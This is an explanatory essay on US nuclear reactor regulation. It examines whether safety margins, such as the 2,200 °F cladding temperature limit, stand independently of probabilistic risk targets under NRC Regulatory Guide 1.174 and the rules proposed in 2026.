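# Safety margins as a requirement independent of probabilistic risk targets

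## Safety margins, defense in depth and risk targets

A safety margin is the distance between the condition engineers expect a system to reach and the condition at which it fails or breaches a set limit. Nuclear regulators ask for margins in temperatures, pressures and stresses throughout a power plant. They also estimate how often serious accidents are likely to happen and compare the estimate with a numerical limit, or risk target.

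These two ways of judging safety can lead to different conclusions. A plant's owner may want to run the reactor at higher power or inspect some pipes less often, and may be able to show that the calculated risk hardly changes. In the United States, this is a change to the plant's licensing basis, the rules, commitments and analyses that its permission to operate is based on. Many such changes need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The NRC's guidance for owners who use risk calculations to justify a change is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. Even when the calculated increase in risk is small, two of the guide's five principles require the change to maintain sufficient safety margins and to be consistent with defense in depth, the practice of arranging successive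 layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm.

### One temperature limit, two margins

Engineers describe a margin with two quantities, load and capacity. The load is what operation or an accident imposes on a component, such as a temperature or a force. The capacity is how much load the component can withstand. Both are uncertain, so a full treatment gives each a probability distribution, but single values are enough to show the idea.

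The fuel in an ordinary water-cooled reactor consists of uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, with water flowing past to carry off the heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel keeps giving off heat even after the chain reaction has stopped, and the cladding gets hotter until emergency pumps refill the core. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing more heat, producing hydrogen and leaving the metal brittle, so a tube may shatter when cold water reaches it.

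The federal rule on loss-of-coolant accidents, first issued in 1974, is in the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. It covers every such accident up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, with water pouring from both ends. The calculated peak cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). This is an acceptance criterion, a fixed limit on a measurable quantity that a safety analysis must show is not exceeded. The rule also limits oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and hydrogen production to 1 percent of what the cladding around the fuel could yield if all of it reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can still cool.

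Suppose a plant's analysis of its worst pipe break gives a peak cladding temperature of 2,110 °F, which is 90 °F (50 °C) below the 2,200 °F limit. In licensing documents, "margin" often means this gap between the calculated value and the limit. The regulator created a second gap, between the limit and the point of actual failure, by choosing where to set the limit. The rule gives no figure for this second gap, and there may be no single figure, because brittleness depends on how long the metal stays hot and how much oxygen it has absorbed, as well as on the peak temperature.

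The distinction matters because either gap can change while the other stays the same. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), a proposal to replace the criteria, cited research that had found new ways for cladding to become brittle in a loss-of-coolant accident. If cladding fails sooner than people had thought, the second gap is smaller too, but the plant in the example still reports the same 90 °F. The NRC's staff sent the Commission a final draft in 2016. The Commission returned it in 2024, and the 2,200 °F limit was still in force in July 2026.

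Outsiders have questioned the limit too. Mark Leyse petitioned the NRC to amend the rule, citing experiments in which bundles of fuel rods were severely damaged. The agency denied the petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, published in January 2021. A later petitioner, Ralph Meyer, wanted to abolish the temperature and oxidation criteria, arguing that engineers misunderstand their technical basis and are wrong to believe the temperature limit prevents runaway oxidation. Meyer proposed instead capping the share of fuel rods that rupture at 1 percent in a small break and 10 percent in a large one. The NRC refused in *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), saying it was already taking a risk-informed approach to emergency cooling. These petitions don't show that the limit is unsafe, but they do show that people can dispute how much protection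 a limit provides for decades after everyone has agreed on the number.

The size of the first gap depends on the method of calculation, because the rule limits a *calculated* temperature. An owner may use a model with features that the NRC prescribes, or a realistic computer model. An owner who uses a realistic model must estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the true result stays within the criteria. Different methods can give different peak temperatures for the same reactor, so the true margin may be larger than the gap if the calculation is pessimistic.

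A rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would make use of this. It would keep the present requirements for pipe breaks up to a "transition" size. For larger and rarer breaks, owners could choose to calculate with expected conditions instead of pessimistic ones. They would no longer have to assume that outside electricity fails, or that one piece of safety equipment is broken at the same time. The calculated temperature would presumably fall without any change to the reactor, and the owner could use the difference, for example to raise power. The NRC acknowledges that some of the resulting changes could raise the overall risk, and the proposal would still require sufficient safety margins and defense in depth. In February 2026, the agency had planned to publish the final version on 23 November. It was still pending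 in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

### Probabilistic risk assessment and the 1986 safety goals

Knowing that the cladding would survive a pipe break does not establish how often pipes break or how often the emergency pumps fail to start. For about two decades, American regulators had no way to calculate these frequencies. They assumed pessimistic accidents, required plants to withstand them, and relied on defense in depth for the rest. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in 2025, dates the first method for quantifying the safety of water-cooled reactors to the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975.

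The method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a calculation of how often accident sequences are expected to occur and what they would cause. Analysts begin with a list of initiating events, such as a pipe break, a loss of outside power or an earthquake, and estimate how many times a year each one happens. They then follow each event through the plant's defenses. Do the pumps start? Does the operator open the right valve? Each combination of answers is a sequence, and some sequences end in a damaged core. In its simplest form the sum is

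core damage frequency = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where each f is the yearly frequency of an initiating event and each p is the chance that the event, once begun, goes on to damage the core. If a certain pipe breaks once in 100,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, that sequence contributes one accident in 100 million reactor-years. A real PRA adds up a very large number of these products.

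The inputs vary a good deal in quality. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to count the failures, but large reactor pipes do not. In reviewing operating experience for the 2026 proposal, the NRC found only a few ruptures of the cooling circuit's passive parts, all smaller than a two-inch pipe. Its frequencies for larger breaks came from a panel of experts, whose estimates it has since checked against computer models of cracking and newer operating records. The panel estimated that breaks 6 to 10 inches across occur about once in 100,000 reactor-years in one of the two common reactor types. That figure is cautious, since it comes from the upper end of the experts' uncertainty range. The sum leaves out any event that analysts did not list.

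American practice mainly uses two outputs. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the reactor core. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the expected number per reactor per year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. LERF is smaller because a damaged core harms few people outside the plant if the containment building around the reactor holds.

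The usual targets are a CDF of 10⁻⁴, or one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and a LERF of 10⁻⁵, one in 100,000. Behind them stand the safety goals that the Commission adopted in August 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island had prompted calls for a clearer statement of how safe a reactor should be. The goals themselves are in words: a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of making electricity. Two numerical health objectives support them:

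- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

So if other accidents kill 5 people in every 10,000 each year, the plant's share may be at most 5 in 10 million. To test a plant directly against these objectives, analysts would have to model weather, evacuation and radiation doses for each site. Regulatory Guide 1.174 therefore uses CDF in place of the cancer objective and LERF in place of the prompt-death objective.

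Only the LERF target follows, more or less, from the 0.1 percent. In 1997 the NRC's staff worked back from existing risk assessments to the frequency at which a plant would meet the prompt-death objective. The CDF target is older than the goals. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's standing panel of expert advisers, proposed a goal of one large fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years, and drafts of the policy in 1982 and 1983 contained a similar limit. The Commission left it out of the 1986 statement, then in 1990 endorsed one in 10,000 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". That year it also decided that the uncertainties were still too large for numerical risk objectives to serve as licensing requirements.

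### Three things a safety margin is not

Defense in depth, which is often mentioned together with safety margins, concerns how many barriers there are and whether they can fail together, while a margin concerns how far one barrier is from its own breaking point. A reactor whose cladding never passed 1,500 °F in any accident, but which had no containment building, would have a wide margin and little depth. In its letter on the *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the ACRS accordingly names them as two cornerstones of nuclear safety. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, trace defense in depth to military strategy, where several lines of defense delay an attacker better than one strong line. They give the engineering example of a ship, where four reasonably reliable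 engines are less likely to fail together than one engine is to fail alone, however much effort goes into perfecting the one. Engines of different types are safer still. In the nuclear field, they trace the idea to a 1957 study of major reactor accidents, which referred to "multiple lines of defense", and they found that people in the field have not always defined defense in depth consistently.

A safety factor, a multiplier that a designer applies in advance, is one way to create a margin. If the designer of a crane hook uses a factor of five, the hook should break only at five times its rated load. The factor is fixed during design, but the margin can change later. It shrinks if the hook rusts or a foreman hangs heavier loads. The cladding rule contains no such multiplier. It sets an upper limit and requires the owner to account for uncertainty when calculating whether the limit is met.

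A safety margin also differs from headroom below a risk target. Headroom is a difference between two frequencies. For example, a plant with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is a factor of five below the target of 10⁻⁴. A safety margin, in the sense of the third principle of Regulatory Guide 1.174, is a distance in degrees, or in units of pressure or force. The NRC's language encourages confusion between the two, because the same guide describes the numerical objectives drawn from the safety goals as an example of a "prudent margin" above the minimum level of protection that the law demands. Headroom and safety margin can move in opposite directions. Suppose an owner increases the reactor's power, which raises the calculated peak cladding temperature from 2,000 to 2,150 °F, and also installs another backup generator. Because losses of power are far more common than large pipe breaks, the total CDF may well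 fall, giving the plant more headroom even though its safety margin has shrunk by 150 °F.

### The question

On the risk figures alone, that owner's proposal is an improvement. The NRC accepts that it could, in theory, have let owners drop any measure that the legal minimum of protection does not require and that either does little to reduce overall risk or costs more than its benefits justify. It says it chose a stricter policy because of uncertainties and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry. But a risk assessment can try to include uncertainty. If an owner widens the error bars, uses the pessimistic end of the range, and still comes in under the target, why should the NRC demand anything more?

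## What Regulatory Guide 1.174 requires

The NRC outlined its approach in an August 1995 policy statement on the use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The Commission wanted its staff to use PRA more in every area of regulation, as far as the methods and data allowed. It also wanted them to keep using the older method of assuming pessimistic accidents, and to use PRA in a way that supported defense in depth.

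The Commission also wanted PRA to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in existing rules and practices, and expected this to ease the burden on owners. PRA could also support new requirements where appropriate. These aims are in some tension, because a safety margin is itself a form of conservatism and the policy includes no test for telling a sufficient margin from an unnecessary one.

The staff then turned the policy into working guidance. The NRC published draft guides for comment in June 1997 and issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 the following year, with a matching chapter of the plan that its reviewers follow. The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of guides last reviewed in February 2026, dates the first version to July 1998 and the revisions to November 2002, May 2011 and January 2018. Revision 3, the 2018 version, is still current. In July 2026 the ACRS referred to it as the guide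 under which the staff review owners' risk-informed requests, which use risk results as one input among several.

A regulatory guide describes a method that the NRC staff will accept, but it is not a regulation, and an owner may use another method that supports the same legal findings. When the NRC issued Revision 3, it did not intend to impose it on plants that already had licenses. The guide applies when an owner wants a change that goes beyond positions the staff has already approved. The NRC normally considers both engineering analysis and risk information for such a change. An owner who declines to supply a risk estimate can still ask for a decision based on the engineering analysis, unless new information has revealed a serious hazard, but the guide provides no similar way to get approval based on a risk estimate alone.

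### Why the NRC chose the stricter policy

The NRC chose what it calls a "more restrictive policy" over a more generous one. The policy allows only small increases in risk, and only with reasonable assurance that the plant keeps enough defense in depth and margin.

The NRC's second reason, the emergence of new safety issues, is harder for an owner to answer than the first, uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure how often a pump fails can enter a wide range of values in the calculation, but they cannot do this for a problem nobody has discovered. For example, no risk assessment could have properly accounted for the new forms of cladding brittleness before researchers found them.

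Undiscovered problems are a reason to be stricter in general, but the NRC could have been stricter simply by permitting smaller increases in risk. To justify requiring safety margins and defense in depth separately, it has to argue that they give a kind of protection that a tighter limit on risk increases would not. It does argue this for defense in depth, which it calls an effective way to account for failures that neither PRA nor traditional engineering analysis reflects. But its guidance on margins mentions only the need to account for "uncertainty in the analysis and data".

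### The five principles

The NRC expects a change to the licensing basis to meet five principles:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is explicitly requesting an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with the defense-in-depth philosophy.
3. The change maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the Commission's safety goals.
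5. The owner monitors the effect of the change by measuring performance.

Owners have to satisfy all five principles. They use the PRA mainly to demonstrate the fourth, although the NRC encourages them to use risk analysis to support the others too. The staff then weigh all the evidence together, which the NRC calls integrated decisionmaking, and no single analysis is enough.

The fifth principle requires the owner to monitor the effects of a change, as a check on the other four principles. If an owner tests certain valves half as often, the engineering case presumably assumes that the valves will keep working about as well as before. The owner therefore has to track their performance and find the cause if they start to fail. The NRC staff worry most about changes that affect a whole class of equipment at once, because unexpected wear could then lead to many failures, possibly from a shared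 cause. Where the analysis is uncertain, the NRC expects the owner to introduce such a change in phases.

An owner may also combine several changes in one request, so that improvements offset increases in risk. The owner who wanted to raise the reactor's power and install another backup generator could request both together. The NRC prefers combined changes to have something in common, such as the same system or the same type of accident, but allows unrelated ones. It also says an owner should not accept more risk from likelier events, such as a leaking steam generator tube, in return for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The owner has to assess each change against the principles separately, as well as the package as a whole, so the power increase would still have to meet the third principle even with the new generator.

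### When a margin is sufficient

The guidance on the third principle fills less than a page, while the guidance on defense in depth fills about ten. According to the NRC, margins are sufficient when two conditions hold:

- The plant meets the applicable codes and standards, or alternatives that the NRC has approved. These are published engineering rules, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels.
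- The plant meets the acceptance criteria in its licensing basis, or the owner proposes revised criteria that leave enough margin for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

The owner chooses the method of analysis, and may propose equivalent guidelines in place of these two conditions.

Neither condition sets a minimum distance between the calculated value and the limit. A plant whose calculated peak cladding temperature rises from 2,000 to 2,150 °F has lost three quarters of its gap below the 2,200 °F limit, but it still meets the limit, and its margin is sufficient as long as it also meets the codes. The requirement that a change "maintains sufficient safety margins" therefore allows an owner to use up nearly all of that gap. It protects the gap between the limit and actual failure, unless the owner justifies a new criterion.

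The option to revise a criterion makes the second condition partly circular, because margins are "sufficient" if they remain "sufficient" under the new criterion. Because the condition refers to uncertainty, an owner who proposes a higher limit has to show reviewers how far the data and the calculation could be wrong, but the NRC does not state how much confidence is enough. The NRC also judges a loss of margin against the individual plant's licensing basis, so two plants with different criteria can make the same physical change and get different answers.

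### Four layers and seven considerations

The NRC starts its description of defense in depth with four layers. The first is a robust design, so that hazards rarely set off an event. The second is the equipment that prevents core damage if an event occurs. The third is containment of the radioactive material if the core is damaged. The fourth is protection of the public from any release, for example by building plants away from large populations and being able to shelter or evacuate people.

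The NRC then gives seven considerations for judging how a change affects these layers:

1. Keep a reasonable balance among the layers. They need not be equally strong, but the change should not significantly weaken any of them.
2. Keep the plant's hardware capable, without relying too much on "programmatic activities" such as inspections, training and manual actions. An owner may use a program to make up for weaker equipment, but replacing an engineered safety function with a program might be excessive.
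3. Keep redundancy, independence and diversity. Redundancy means duplicate equipment. Independence means that the duplicates do not rely on the same supports, such as one power supply, and diversity means that they work on different principles or come from different manufacturers. How much of each a system needs depends on how often the plant will call on it and what would follow if it failed.
4. Keep adequate defenses against common-cause failures, in which one cause, such as a maintenance mistake, disables several components at once.
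5. Keep multiple barriers around the radioactive material. The main ones are the cladding, the boundary of the cooling circuit and the containment building.
6. Keep sufficient defenses against human error. A change should not depend on new operator actions that the owner cannot show to be highly reliable, or make existing tasks much harder.
7. Continue to meet the intent of the plant's design criteria, the minimum requirements in its licensing basis.

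The NRC does not intend these considerations to prevent changes to a plant's design. It assumes that the existing plant is consistent with defense in depth, apart from any known violations, and asks how the proposed change would affect defense in depth. An owner may achieve defense in depth in a new way, and may replace one defense against common-cause failure with another.

Defense in depth is a principle separate from risk, but owners do not always need separate evidence for it. For redundancy, the NRC asks the owner to show that any reduction does not significantly increase risk, which owners would naturally do with a PRA. For the balance among layers of defense, the NRC accepts PRA results as supporting evidence but not as the only evidence, because PRAs do not include "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms."

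### The numerical regions

For the fourth principle, the NRC sorts changes into three regions according to how much they increase core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF). The limits of each region are expressed per reactor-year, and those for LERF are one-tenth of those for CDF.

| Region | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| III, very small | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | The NRC considers the change whether or not the owner has calculated the total |
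| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers the change only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ for CDF, or 10⁻⁵ for LERF |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

A change has to pass on both measures. If it clearly lowers one of them, it meets the principle for that measure.

An increase of 10⁻⁶ means an average of one extra core-damage accident in a million reactor-years. If a hundred reactors each had an increase of that size, there would be an average of one extra accident among them every 10,000 years. Even so, a very small increase does not guarantee approval. If there are signs that a plant's total CDF is well above 10⁻⁴, such as a partial risk assessment with a result already above that level or a troubled plant history, the NRC wants the owner to concentrate on lowering the total.

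Small increases can also add up. Twenty changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ would all fall in the lowest region, but together they would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than the NRC would normally consider in a single request. The NRC therefore expects the decision to account for the cumulative effect of past changes.

The boundaries between regions are "intentionally blurry", partly to show that the NRC has discretion and partly because PRA results are approximate. For example, a PRA groups pipe breaks of many sizes into a few classes and treats every break in a class like the worst one. Simplifications like this make some results too high, and others make results too low. An increase of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is not meaningfully different from one of 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, so a sharp line between them would imply more precision than the calculation has.

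The boundaries between regions are blurred, so an owner whose change falls in Region I or II may argue that the NRC should treat it as if it belonged in the next region down, because the model omits some of its benefits or exaggerates some of the risks. The NRC reviews a request more intensively as the result approaches a boundary, and expects the owner to explain the benefits of the change and whether a version with a smaller effect on risk would be practical. The boundaries are firm only where owners can approve changes without an NRC review. In those cases, an owner whose figures exceed the guidelines has to bring the case to the NRC.

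### Why owners compare mean values

An owner compares a mean value with these boundaries. Analysts do not know exactly how often a pump fails, so they assign probabilities to a range of possible values, and a computer uses those ranges in the model to calculate a probability distribution for CDF. The NRC says the mean of that distribution is the appropriate number to use because of the way it developed the guidelines.

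Means have practical advantages too. They can be added, so an owner can sum the mean risks from fires, floods and equipment failures to get the mean of the total, which does not generally work with medians or upper limits. And they give weight to unlikely but bad possibilities. Suppose analysts believe that there is a 90 percent chance that a change adds 10⁻⁷ to CDF and a 10 percent chance that it adds 10⁻⁵. The mean increase is

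0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁶

The most likely value is only a tenth of the boundary for a very small increase, but the mean is just above it.

A calculated mean can be too low if it treats repeated appearances of the same unknown as independent. Suppose the core is damaged only if two identical pumps both fail, and the chance that a pump fails is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The average is 0.01, and squaring it gives 1 × 10⁻⁴ for both pumps. This is too low because if the true figure is high for one pump, it is high for the other. Squaring each possibility before taking the average gives the correct mean of 1.81 × 10⁻⁴, nearly twice as much. The NRC expects owners to account for this effect or show that it does not matter to the decision.

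A mean reflects only the uncertainty that the analysts put into the model. The NRC considers the mean adequate for uncertain input values, but accepts that analysts cannot deal as formally with doubts about the model itself or what it leaves out.

### A change that passes on risk and fails on margin

Suppose an owner applies to raise a reactor's power. The PRA shows that the change would add 4 × 10⁻⁷ to CDF and 3 × 10⁻⁸ to LERF. Both increases are very small by the NRC's definition, and nothing suggests that the plant's total risk is high, so the change passes Principle 4. However, the owner's analysis of the largest pipe break now gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,215 °C (2,219 °F), which is 11 °C above the acceptance criterion of 1,204 °C, so the change fails Principle 3.

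The two results are compatible because the largest pipe breaks are so rare. If such a break happens four times in ten million reactor-years, a change that takes the plant from surviving every one to surviving none raises the total CDF by only 4 × 10⁻⁷. The fourth principle alone would therefore let an owner give up the plant's ability to survive an accident that the NRC requires it to survive. The third principle prevents this, at least until the owner makes a case for a different limit.

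The owner could ask for a smaller power increase, or repeat the calculation with a more realistic model, which might give a temperature below the limit. The owner could also try to justify a revised criterion, perhaps with experiments showing that this type of cladding stays intact at higher temperatures. The revised criterion would have to leave enough margin for uncertainty in those experiments and in the temperature calculation. Because the 1,204 °C limit is in a federal regulation, the owner would also need an exemption to satisfy Principle 1 under the present rules. The ACRS notes that the rule proposed in July 2026 would let owners propose alternatives to many such limits without an exemption.

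### Industry objections to the 2017 draft

Most of the new material in Revision 3 concerned defense in depth. In 2011, after a dispute over emergency pumps that relied on pressure inside the containment building, the Commission told the staff to explain the idea more precisely. It repeated the instruction in 2016. The staff published a draft in April 2017, and four nuclear industry organizations commented on it. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* contains their objections and the agency's answers.

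The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that the draft's seven defense-in-depth "factors" might be "overly prescriptive". It pointed out that the Commission, in the same 2016 instructions, had decided against a formal agency-wide definition of defense in depth and against criteria for judging whether a plant has enough. It suggested calling the seven items "considerations", and the NRC agreed. The change was largely in name, because owners still have to address all seven, even if only to explain briefly why one does not apply.

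The institute also wanted to delete the seventh item, on the intent of the plant's design criteria. It called the item subjective, because nobody had defined the intent of each criterion, and redundant, because the regulations already contain the criteria. The NRC kept the item because it considered complying with the regulations and meeting the intent of the design criteria to be separate questions. Its reply did not define "intent", so it did not resolve the complaint about subjectivity.

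The institute also asked whether small effects on several of the seven considerations could amount to a significant effect overall. The NRC said they could, and that such a change might then be inconsistent with defense in depth. The NRC's final text is less clear, because a change passes if it has no significant effect on a single consideration "or" no significant collective effect. Read literally, this would let a change pass by meeting the first test even if it failed the second, which the NRC's reply was supposed to rule out.

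Southern Nuclear, a company that operates reactors, went further and asked the NRC to settle some questions about defense in depth on the basis of good risk figures. One of its proposals concerned how long a plant may keep running while safety equipment is out of service. Southern complained that the agency's technical reviewers were blocking extensions of this time because they disagreed about how much redundancy would remain. It wanted the guide to say that if the requested time met the risk criteria, the owner would not have to show that the plant could still cope with a single further failure. The NRC acknowledged that people had interpreted defense in depth inconsistently, but refused to add the sentence. It said so much detail did not belong in the guide and the Commission might find it too prescriptive, the same objection the industry had made to the seven factors.

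Southern also proposed letting an owner who weakens a defense against common-cause failure compensate by reducing the plant's total risk in some other way. The NRC rejected this too, saying that lowering the total risk does not defend against common-cause failure. This is probably the clearest statement in the exchange that a lower total risk does not replace a specific protection, though it concerned defense in depth rather than safety margins. None of the Nuclear Energy Institute's 35 numbered comments challenged the two conditions for sufficient margins, perhaps because those conditions already left owners so much room.

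That room for judgment may soon matter more, because a rule proposed in July 2026 would let owners approve some changes themselves. The increase in CDF would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the increase in LERF below 5 × 10⁻⁸, half the present limits for a very small increase. Total CDF and LERF would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, and the plant would have to keep adequate defense in depth and sufficient safety margins. The ACRS found that the draft guidance gives plenty of detail on the risk figures but little on how an owner should judge defense in depth and safety margins, beyond documenting and justifying how the plant maintains them. The NRC's staff now check those judgments when they review a request under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The committee recommended that the staff concentrate on these judgments in their first audits or inspections of changes that owners had approved themselves.

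## What it means for a margin to be independent of the risk estimate

An owner whose cladding would run 11 °C over its limit cannot get approval by pointing to a very small increase in core damage frequency (CDF). In that respect the margin is independent of the risk estimate. The word has two other meanings, however, and a margin can be independent in one sense but not in another:

- A margin is independent *in decision* if the owner cannot use a good risk figure to make up for failing it.
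- It is independent *in evidence* if engineers demonstrate it by some analysis other than the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), such as a calculation of heat and water flow or a strength test.
- It is independent *in definition* if the people who set the limit did not derive it from risk figures.

The cladding limit is currently independent in all three senses. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set it in 1974, a year before the first PRA method for water-cooled reactors appeared. Owners check it by calculating heat and water flow, and they must meet it even if their CDF is low.

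The definition of tornado protection depends partly on how often strong winds occur, because the NRC already uses thresholds based on data to choose the winds, floods and earthquakes that a plant must withstand. Engineers do not use the PRA to calculate whether the walls would hold in the chosen wind. For duplicate safety equipment, the evidence can depend on the PRA, because an owner may defend the loss of a spare pump by calculating that it would not significantly increase risk.

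Experts disagree about whether defense in depth should be defined independently of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Enhancement of the Use of Defense-in-Depth and Safety Margin...* (Ferrante, Fleming and colleagues, 2022), a paper based on work for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, describes two schools. "Structuralists" believe that defense in depth is built into the regulations, so a plant that complies with them has it. "Rationalists" see it as the measures that compensate for whatever is uncertain or missing in a PRA. On the rationalist view, nobody can say how much defense in depth a plant needs without first looking at its PRA.

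The structuralist view avoids that dependence, but it assumes that the people who wrote the regulations had in mind a plant like the one being licensed. Draft NRC guidance from July 2026 takes the structuralist view, stating that compliance with the main licensing rules inherently provides adequate defense in depth. The ACRS agreed for large water-cooled reactors, whose operating history shaped the rules, but doubted this for new designs with unfamiliar coolants and safety systems.

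### Conjunctive tests, trade-offs and defaults

*Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson, 2016) endorses Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson's view that PRA and safety factors are "complementary rather than mutually exclusive". This view leaves open what a regulator should do when the two give conflicting results.

Under a conjunctive test, a change has to meet every condition. Under a weighted trade-off, a good result on one condition can make up for a bad result on another. To compare them, take the power increase that raises the peak cladding temperature to 1,215 °C, against a limit of 1,204 °C, and adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ to CDF, against a boundary of 10⁻⁶ for a very small increase. Dividing each result by its limit gives

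T = 1,215 / 1,204 ≈ 1.01 and R = (4 × 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻⁶ = 0.4

A conjunctive test requires both T and R to be at most 1, so the change fails. A trade-off with equal weights requires only that their average be at most 1. The average is about 0.70, so the change passes.

With R at 0.4, the trade-off would allow T to reach 1.6, or about 1,926 °C, which is above zirconium's melting point of about 1,855 °C. The risk figure would not rise to prevent this, because the PRA in this example already counts every large pipe break as core damage once the limit is exceeded. A regulator could reduce the size of the allowed breach by giving the risk figure less weight, but any trade-off of this form allows some breach.

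Under the NRC's rules for standardized reactor designs, an owner who wants an exemption from part of a certified design needs special circumstances that outweigh any loss of safety from making the plant less standard. At Vogtle Units 3 and 4, the only reactors that have reached commercial operation under this licensing process, the NRC approved numerous exemptions and never refused one on this ground alone, though perhaps none of the requests deserved refusal. The NRC now proposes to delete the test because it is often a burden and brings little benefit.

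A third option is a default margin, which applies until someone produces better evidence. Whether it is independent of the risk estimate depends on what counts as better evidence. If experiments show that a new alloy stays intact at 1,230 °C, a regulator who raises the limit is relying on evidence about where the cladding fails, not on a risk estimate. But if the regulator raises the limit because the pipe is estimated to almost never break, the owner has used a risk estimate to escape the margin, since that estimate provides no information about the cladding. A non-waivable margin, which an owner must keep regardless of the risk estimate, can therefore still change as engineers learn more about the physical limits.

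### Four test cases

If a margin is independent in decision, failing it blocks a change even when the risk figure is excellent. The NRC tells owners to evaluate changes in a way that "ensures that all principles are met", so failing any one of them is enough to block a change.

The rules on how long a plant may run with safety equipment out of service are a simple example. Kee and Johnson describe a scheme, first used at a two-reactor site in 2007, in which the owner calculates the permitted time from the accumulated risk, up to a fixed maximum of 30 days. If the missing equipment raises CDF by 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year and the owner may accumulate a core damage probability of 10⁻⁵, the calculation would allow a fifth of a year, or 73 days, but the owner must still stop at 30. The maximum is a limit on time, not a physical margin, but it is independent in decision in the same way.

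People may have applied this test less strictly than it was written. Ferrante and colleagues report that in many early applications, satisfying the principles of safety margins and defense in depth "was not considered an issue", either because people assumed both were robust or because the risk results were far below the limits. They do not say how many applications this was true of. In those cases, a low risk estimate may have kept people from checking for a failed margin, though it did not overrule one.

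Suppose a plant's cladding would stay below 1,600 °F in the worst pipe break, and the owner wants to remove a backup generator, which would raise core damage frequency (CDF) by 3 × 10⁻⁵. The wide margin in a pipe break does not help if the plant loses all power and its pumps stop. The NRC would not normally consider such a large increase in risk, so an ample margin does not make up for a failed risk figure.

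The owner has some room to argue, because the NRC treats its risk boundaries as approximate. A margin analysis can legitimately help if it shows that the fuel would survive an accident that the PRA counts as core damage. The owner can then correct the PRA, so the margin changes the risk estimate instead of outweighing it. A margin analysis can also count against the owner, because the NRC treats a potential vulnerability found this way as a sign that the plant's total CDF may be too high, even if the owner has never calculated the total.

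The two kinds of analysis also share some inputs. To calculate CDF, analysts must first know how many pumps are enough to keep the core cool, which they work out with models of heat and water flow. Engineers use similar models to calculate the cladding temperature. An error in these models could make both the margin and the risk figure look better than they are, so a margin that is independent in evidence may still share the PRA's mistakes.

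**A limit rewritten because a PRA calls the event rare.** Under the draft guidance from July 2026, owners would sort events by the estimated frequency of whatever starts them. They would use the upper 95 percent confidence bound, which is more cautious than a mean. The ACRS describes three groups:

| Frequency per reactor-year | What the owner has to analyze |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | The event under traditional, pessimistic assumptions |
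| From 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁴ | The event under realistic conditions, with credit for equipment outside the strictest safety class; the owner still has to justify the margins as sufficient |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Nothing, unless another regulation requires it |

If analysts lower their estimate for an event from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and no other regulation covers that event, the owner no longer has to show any margin for it, even if nothing about the plant has changed. The NRC has not excused a failed margin, because it no longer requires one. Judging margins independently of the risk estimate therefore achieves little here if the estimate still determines which margins are required.

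The estimate is only part of a risk calculation, because it covers how often an event begins but not the chance that the event goes on to damage the core. The NRC chose this measure partly because estimating the frequencies of whole accident sequences would typically require a full risk assessment. Even so, the frequency estimate could determine whether an owner has to show a margin.

Using risk information to choose which events to cover can be a good thing. The NRC added requirements for the loss of all alternating-current power, and for accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically, after operating experience provided new information about their risks. If it had refused to use that information, it might have left both out.

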